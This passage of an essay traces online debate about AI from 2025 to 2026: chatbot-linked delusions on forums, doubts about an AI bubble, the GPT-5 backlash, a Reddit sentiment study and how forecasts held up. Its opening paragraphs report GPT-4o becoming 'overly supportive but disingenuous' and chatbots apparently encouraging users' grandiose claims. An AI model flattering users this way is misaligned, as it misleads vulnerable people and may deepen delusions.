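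OpenAI had recently conceded that it focused too much on short-term feedback when developing GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". This supports the claim about flattery but doesn't establish that flattery caused the delusions, since some of these users may have held strange beliefs before using a chatbot. The moderators were also judging strangers' mental states from their posts, and no clinician appears to have examined the cases.

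LessWrong, where many members worry about AI, had the same problem. In *Raemon's Shortform*, one of the site's moderators wrote that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about an "emergent, recursive process" they had discovered while talking to a language model. The moderator suspected that chatbots were recommending LessWrong as a place to publish. So r/accelerate's enthusiasm for AI can't have been the only cause of such posts.

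r/accelerate's rule against decels didn't cover users who thought they had built a god, because they weren't trying to slow AI down. The moderators had to reject some pro-AI claims as false and tell an enthusiastic membership that current chatbots were harming people, which doomers and skeptics would also have said.

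## How doubt about an AI bubble grew

OpenAI gave people who doubted the AI boom some support in August 2025. It released GPT-5 on August 7, and many users were disappointed. About a week later, Sam Altman told reporters that investors were overexcited about AI.

It is unclear when talk of an AI bubble became common on r/singularity. No 2025 threads from the forum have turned up about GPT-5, Altman's remarks or businesses' poor returns from AI. The evidence about the summer of 2025 comes from other subreddits, other forums, bloggers and the press, so it can show which arguments were circulating but not how many members of r/singularity accepted them.

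### Three claims behind one word

*Is the AI industry in a bubble*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines an economic bubble as a period when asset prices greatly exceed what long-term fundamentals justify. One of its examples is the dot-com bubble, when investors expected too much growth from internet companies.

That definition concerns only prices. People arguing about an AI bubble often add that AI progress is stalling, or that AGI is much further away than enthusiasts think. AI companies can be overvalued even if both of those claims are false.

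Suppose five companies are developing AI and investors value each at $200 billion, or $1 trillion in total. AGI arrives in the year the enthusiasts predicted, but the five products are nearly identical, so the companies undercut each other and their customers get most of the benefit. One company ends up worth $400 billion and the other four $50 billion each. Someone who bought shares in all five has lost 40%, and someone who picked one of the four losers has lost 75%.

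Even if AI shares are too expensive, it doesn't follow that AGI is decades away. The two claims are still related. If progress stalled, companies would probably miss the profits needed to justify their share prices, and if share prices crashed, developers would have less money for chips and data centers.

In December 2025, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, treated high share prices and the promise of AI as separate issues. The Bank had just estimated that US share valuations were at their most stretched since the dot-com bubble (Insurance Journal, 2025). In the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*, Bailey said he hoped AI would be the next general purpose technology, raising productivity across whole economies, but that this didn't mean "everybody is going to win". He also said the big AI companies differed from those of the dot-com years because they already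 had positive cash flows.

Others treated these claims as one argument. In *Things are so desperate at OpenAI*, Gary Marcus recalled warning that scaling (training larger models on more data) wouldn't lead to AGI and might not turn a profit. He then called GPT-5 "an immense disappointment" and wrote that nobody still believed AGI was imminent. Marcus had argued for each position before, but one company's disappointing model is much better evidence about that model than about the industry's profits or when AGI will arrive.

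### The reception of GPT-5

Altman conceded only that investors were paying too much. *Sam Altman Says the Quiet Part Out Loud* (Landymore) quoted him as saying, "When bubbles happen, smart people get overexcited about a kernel of truth". The kernel was presumably the technology. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Thinks We're in an AI Bubble* (Shibu, 2025) reported that he called the valuations of some startups "insane" and compared the situation to the dot-com boom. *Wall Street isn't worried about an AI bubble. Sam Altman is* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Wall Street analysts expected the boom to continue and that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were still increasing their spending. In September, according to *OpenAI board chair doubles down on CEO Sam Altman's belief* (Rogelberg, 2025), OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, agreed with Altman and predicted that many people would lose a lot of money.

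People who complained that progress was stalling were mostly comparing GPT-5 with earlier versions. A critic named Falcon told Fortune (2025) that each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had been a massive jump. "Four to five was not noticeably better," Falcon said. OpenAI had strengthened the complaint by presenting GPT-5 as a significant step toward AGI.

On r/ChatGPT, many users were angry for more practical reasons. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, OpenAI had moved everyone to GPT-5 without warning, including people who preferred older models. Some said the change disrupted their work, and others missed GPT-4o's personality. Users also suspected OpenAI of cutting costs, and one, quoted by the news site Futurism, compared GPT-5 to "Shrinkflation", in which a company sells a smaller product at the same price. Users could have all of these complaints and still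 expect AGI in 2027.

*Notes and updates on GPT-5*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, describes a mostly disappointed mood on X (formerly Twitter). Some people there did move their AI timelines later, and a few talked about the end of progress from pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. According to the post, GPT-5 wasn't a big step up from GPT-4, but AI progress hadn't stalled.

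Enthusiasts reasonably replied that the gains had come between the numbered versions. In *GPT-5*, the blogger thezvi quoted the policy writer Dean Ball, who thought models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. For the later date, Ball cited o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. People already using o3 had received much of the improvement they expected from GPT-5. Daniel Eth, also quoted there, pointed out that if another company released a better model, people might switch from saying AI had hit a wall to saying OpenAI had lost its lead.

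Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to change society gradually, but even they were wary of people who moved toward that view because GPT-5 had disappointed them. A section heading in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) warns that such readers may not have understood the view.

### How Reddit's opinion of chatbots changed

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) provides the best measurements of this period. It uses 668,063 posts written in 20 subreddits between October 2022 and December 2025. The sample consists of forums about particular companies and products, such as r/ClaudeAI, r/GeminiAI and r/grok, and does not include r/singularity. Two subreddits, r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI, account for 68% of the posts. The results are therefore evidence about Reddit's AI users in general.

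The researchers used a language model to identify the AI models mentioned in each post. If a post mentioned only one AI model, the language model also labeled the post as positive, neutral or negative toward it. As a check, three people labeled 150 posts, and the language model's F1 score against their majority verdict was 0.82.

Overall, 38% of the posts were negative and 20% positive. The trends differed by company:

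- **OpenAI:** negative posts rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% by late 2025, mostly at the expense of neutral ones.
- **Google:** negative posts rose slightly more slowly, by about five percentage points a year.
- **Anthropic:** negative posts fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% two years later, while positive posts rose from 20% to 35%.

The community's opinion of OpenAI began to decline long before GPT-5. Negative posts rose steadily during the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Rahimzadeh and colleagues didn't follow individual users, so changes in who was posting could explain much of any of these trends.

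They also compared posts from equal periods before and after each release (46 days on either side for OpenAI). These were some of the largest shifts, in percentage points:

| Release | Positive posts | Negative posts | What people discussed more |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 | Errors, outages and censorship |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 | Lost features and worse performance |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 | +8.0 | Unmet expectations, reliability and Elon Musk |
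| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 | Programming with Claude Code |

The response to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, shows that people can react negatively to a model without thinking that AI is stalling. Posts about it jumped from 119 to 2,253, and many new users couldn't get it to load. Those who compared it with other models often admired its abilities and low price. After GPT-5, too, the complaints that grew most were about the product. They became less common when OpenAI released GPT-5.1. Rahimzadeh and colleagues call this a partial recovery because people were less angry but not especially enthusiastic.

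### How the doubts have held up

The claim that AI progress was stalling has proved the least accurate. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd found that what they promised would take six months usually took six to eighteen.

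Todd's own wrong predictions are especially relevant because he made them in or after the month of GPT-5's release. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% a year before that. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected that AI would not solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which carry million-dollar rewards, until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026.

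Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But he also scored his own forecasts, and the test results don't depend on his opinion. He reports no large effect on GDP or employment so far, as he and most other forecasters expected, so skeptics are still right that high test scores haven't transformed the economy.

It is harder to say whether enthusiasts' timelines were too short, because most of the dates they predicted haven't arrived. Some predictions have already failed, such as David Shapiro's forecast that AGI would arrive in 2024. But Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AGI arrives unusually early. At that pace, developments two years away in the scenario would take 2.2 to 2.9 years. Anyone who pushed their timeline out by a decade because of GPT-5 probably overreacted.

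By November 2026, a careful skeptic could agree about where AI was heading and still object to short timelines. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, considers the view that AI will soon automate AI research, quickly surpass the most capable humans and then transform the world. He points out that each part of this view combines a claim about the direction of change with a claim about its speed and scale. Someone can accept that AI will do more of the research and still doubt that this will produce a century of progress in ten years.

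The claim that AI companies are overvalued has held up best, although it remains unsettled. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system was more likely to spread. But it also said that AI investment had supported global growth and that the most advanced models were still becoming more capable.

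Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank of England's estimate that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. Their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceeded $4 trillion. Dina's *Not everybody always wins* (2026), a report from October, gives a higher figure of about $450 billion for AI debt issued in 2026, presumably because it includes more kinds of borrowers. In one week of November, companies on the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4 trillion in market value, before prices partly recovered. According to now Finance's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, the bank thought that even after the falls, valuations looked high on some measures and depended heavily on AI delivering the expected profits.

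Enthusiasts can answer that customers are paying for AI. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had already reached $100 billion by July. That is strong evidence of demand, but it doesn't settle whether the shares are worth their price, because revenue isn't profit and investors had already priced in a lot of growth.

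Worry about a bubble had also spread well beyond AI forums. In June 2026, *Americans Increasingly Alarmed About Tech Industry's Looming AI Bubble* (Wilkins, 2026) reported on a poll by the news platform Haystack News, in which 55% of more than 4,100 respondents were "very concerned" about a bubble and another 14.5% were "somewhat concerned". People who answer a news platform's poll may be more worried than other Americans, and a single poll can't show how fast the worry grew.

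### The forum's arguments in 2026

By 2026, at least one regular reader, who signs as Chimph, thought that r/singularity had moved on from arguments between accelerationists and skeptics. Chimph's *The Singularity Is Becoming a Deployment Problem*, from the newsletter The Lurk Report, describes a month of the forum's posts. Chimph chose which threads to discuss and did not compare the month with earlier ones, so this is one observer's impression.

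In Chimph's view, members were now arguing about what counts as evidence. Robots were the most popular subject, with 26 posts and more than 48,000 upvotes, but some commenters complained about staged demonstrations. One member, tired of robot acrobatics, wrote "show it doing laundry and folding clothes". Members debated whether a mathematical result produced with AI's help should change their timelines. They also disagreed about which experts to trust. When a DeepMind researcher's views on consciousness came up, someone mocked Reddit users for thinking they knew better.

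The other argument was about who would own the systems. In a thread about Altman and universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, one member wrote that it "would be insufficient if 20 people owned everything" and wanted the public to own a share of the world's businesses. In another thread, the joke was that Anthropic would account for all of global GDP within 21 months. The newsletter doesn't mention a bubble, and the members it quotes on the economy seem more worried that AI companies will succeed and keep the proceeds than that they will fail.
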